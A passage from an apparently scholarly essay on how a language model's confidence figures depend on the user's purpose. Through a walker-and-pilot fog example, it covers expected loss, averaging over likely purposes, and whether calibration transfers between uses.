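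The formula keeps the two separate, because the probabilities *P* stay fixed and only the loss changes. Baan and colleagues similarly let an agent's needs determine how much detail a description of a possible world includes. They also point out that the subjectivist tradition of Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti treats probability as an expression of a person's preferences. Even in that tradition, a coherent person's beliefs don't vary with each purpose, so the same person uses the same probability of fog to plan a walk and to bring in a ship.

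This reply succeeds if the program reports the probability of a stated claim, such as 0.60 that the visibility is at least 1 km. The pilot's purpose determines which claim is assessed, but it doesn't affect how probable that claim is. The reply fails if the program reports only the expected loss and calls it confidence. The pilot's figure rose from 0.40 to 0.60 when mistakes in fog became more serious, even though the weather hadn't changed, so "risk" is a better name for it.

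The reply also depends on treating the model's answer frequencies as its beliefs. Wang and Holmes adopt this as a working assumption, so choosing a utility doesn't answer Keeling and Street's doubts about that assumption.

### When nobody has stated a purpose

A general assistant often doesn't know why someone is asking a question. Sometimes the question itself shows what kind of answer is needed. Tomov and colleagues observe that "What is the capital of Namibia?" calls for a city, and a request to rate an essay from 0 to 10 calls for a number. But a walker and a pilot could both ask "Is it foggy?", and the question doesn't show how serious a mistake would be for either of them. Comparing answers in light of the question, as Hoche and colleagues do, doesn't supply that information. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) recommends letting practitioners define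 their own utilities, which is realistic for a specialised tool but less so for a chat assistant with a billion users.

The assistant could average over likely purposes. If nine in ten people who ask are walkers and the rest are pilots for whom both mistakes are equally bad, the expected loss of "mist" is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.265. "Mist" happens to suit both groups, so averaging leads to a good answer. But 0.265 is close to the walkers' expected loss of 0.25 and much too low for the pilots, whose expected loss is 0.40.

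The assistant could instead report the probabilities of "fog", "mist" and "clear" and leave the rest to the user. The walker would add the first two probabilities, and the pilot would add the last two. This works for every purpose that depends only on those three states, but not for a pilot whose limit is 500 metres. Any list of states could be more detailed, so no list can serve everyone. These accounts can therefore provide probabilities that are useful for many purposes, but they can't give one confidence figure that suits an unstated purpose. When the stakes seem high, the assistant should probably ask what the user's purpose is.

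### Vague answers again

To set the loss for answering "fog" when the correct answer is "mist", someone has to decide how much the difference matters. That looks like the judgement about sameness that the utility was supposed to replace. Wang and Holmes used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether answers were consistent, and Ilia and Aziz needed a judge of adequacy. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* notes that a utility comparing two answers is often hard to define.

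A purpose can still make the judgement easier, because "Would the walker do anything differently?" is a clearer question than "Do these words mean the same?" It also helps with nuances. A hospital that is only counting incidents has no reason to separate "blunder" from "error", but one deciding whether to discipline the nurse does.

The accounts can meet this objection when the purpose supplies a test that doesn't use the vague word, and otherwise only in part. The pilot's rule has an exact limit, so it settles the case at 1,000 metres. If the rule were only "do not enter in fog", the pilot would have to decide whether visibility of 1,000 metres counted as fog, and the utility would be as vague as the word. Defining the loss in terms of visibility in metres would help, because the danger to a ship depends on how far the pilot can see. But if the model's answer is just "fog", someone must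 still estimate what distances it covers.

### From one purpose to another

Knowing that the probability of "fog or mist" is 0.75 helps the walker, but the pilot needs the probability of "fog" alone, which could be anything from 0 to 0.75. *Foundations of Stochastic Lexical Calculus* (2026) states the general condition that grouped probabilities are enough for a later use only if that use doesn't depend on differences within the groups.

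Keeping the ungrouped probabilities solves this part of the problem, but calibration may still not carry over from one purpose to another. Suppose that on mornings when the model gives "fog" 0.40, "mist" 0.35 and "clear" 0.25, the air is clear a quarter of the time and misty the rest. The walker can rely on the model, because it is 75% confident of fog or mist and right 75% of the time. For the pilot, the model is badly underconfident, because it gives a probability of only 0.60 to visibility of at least 1 km, which occurs every time.

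None of the accounts removes this limit, but Dixon's method allows for it by requiring a new test whenever the list of states changes. A harbour that has tested a model for walkers would have to retest it before giving the model's figures to pilots.
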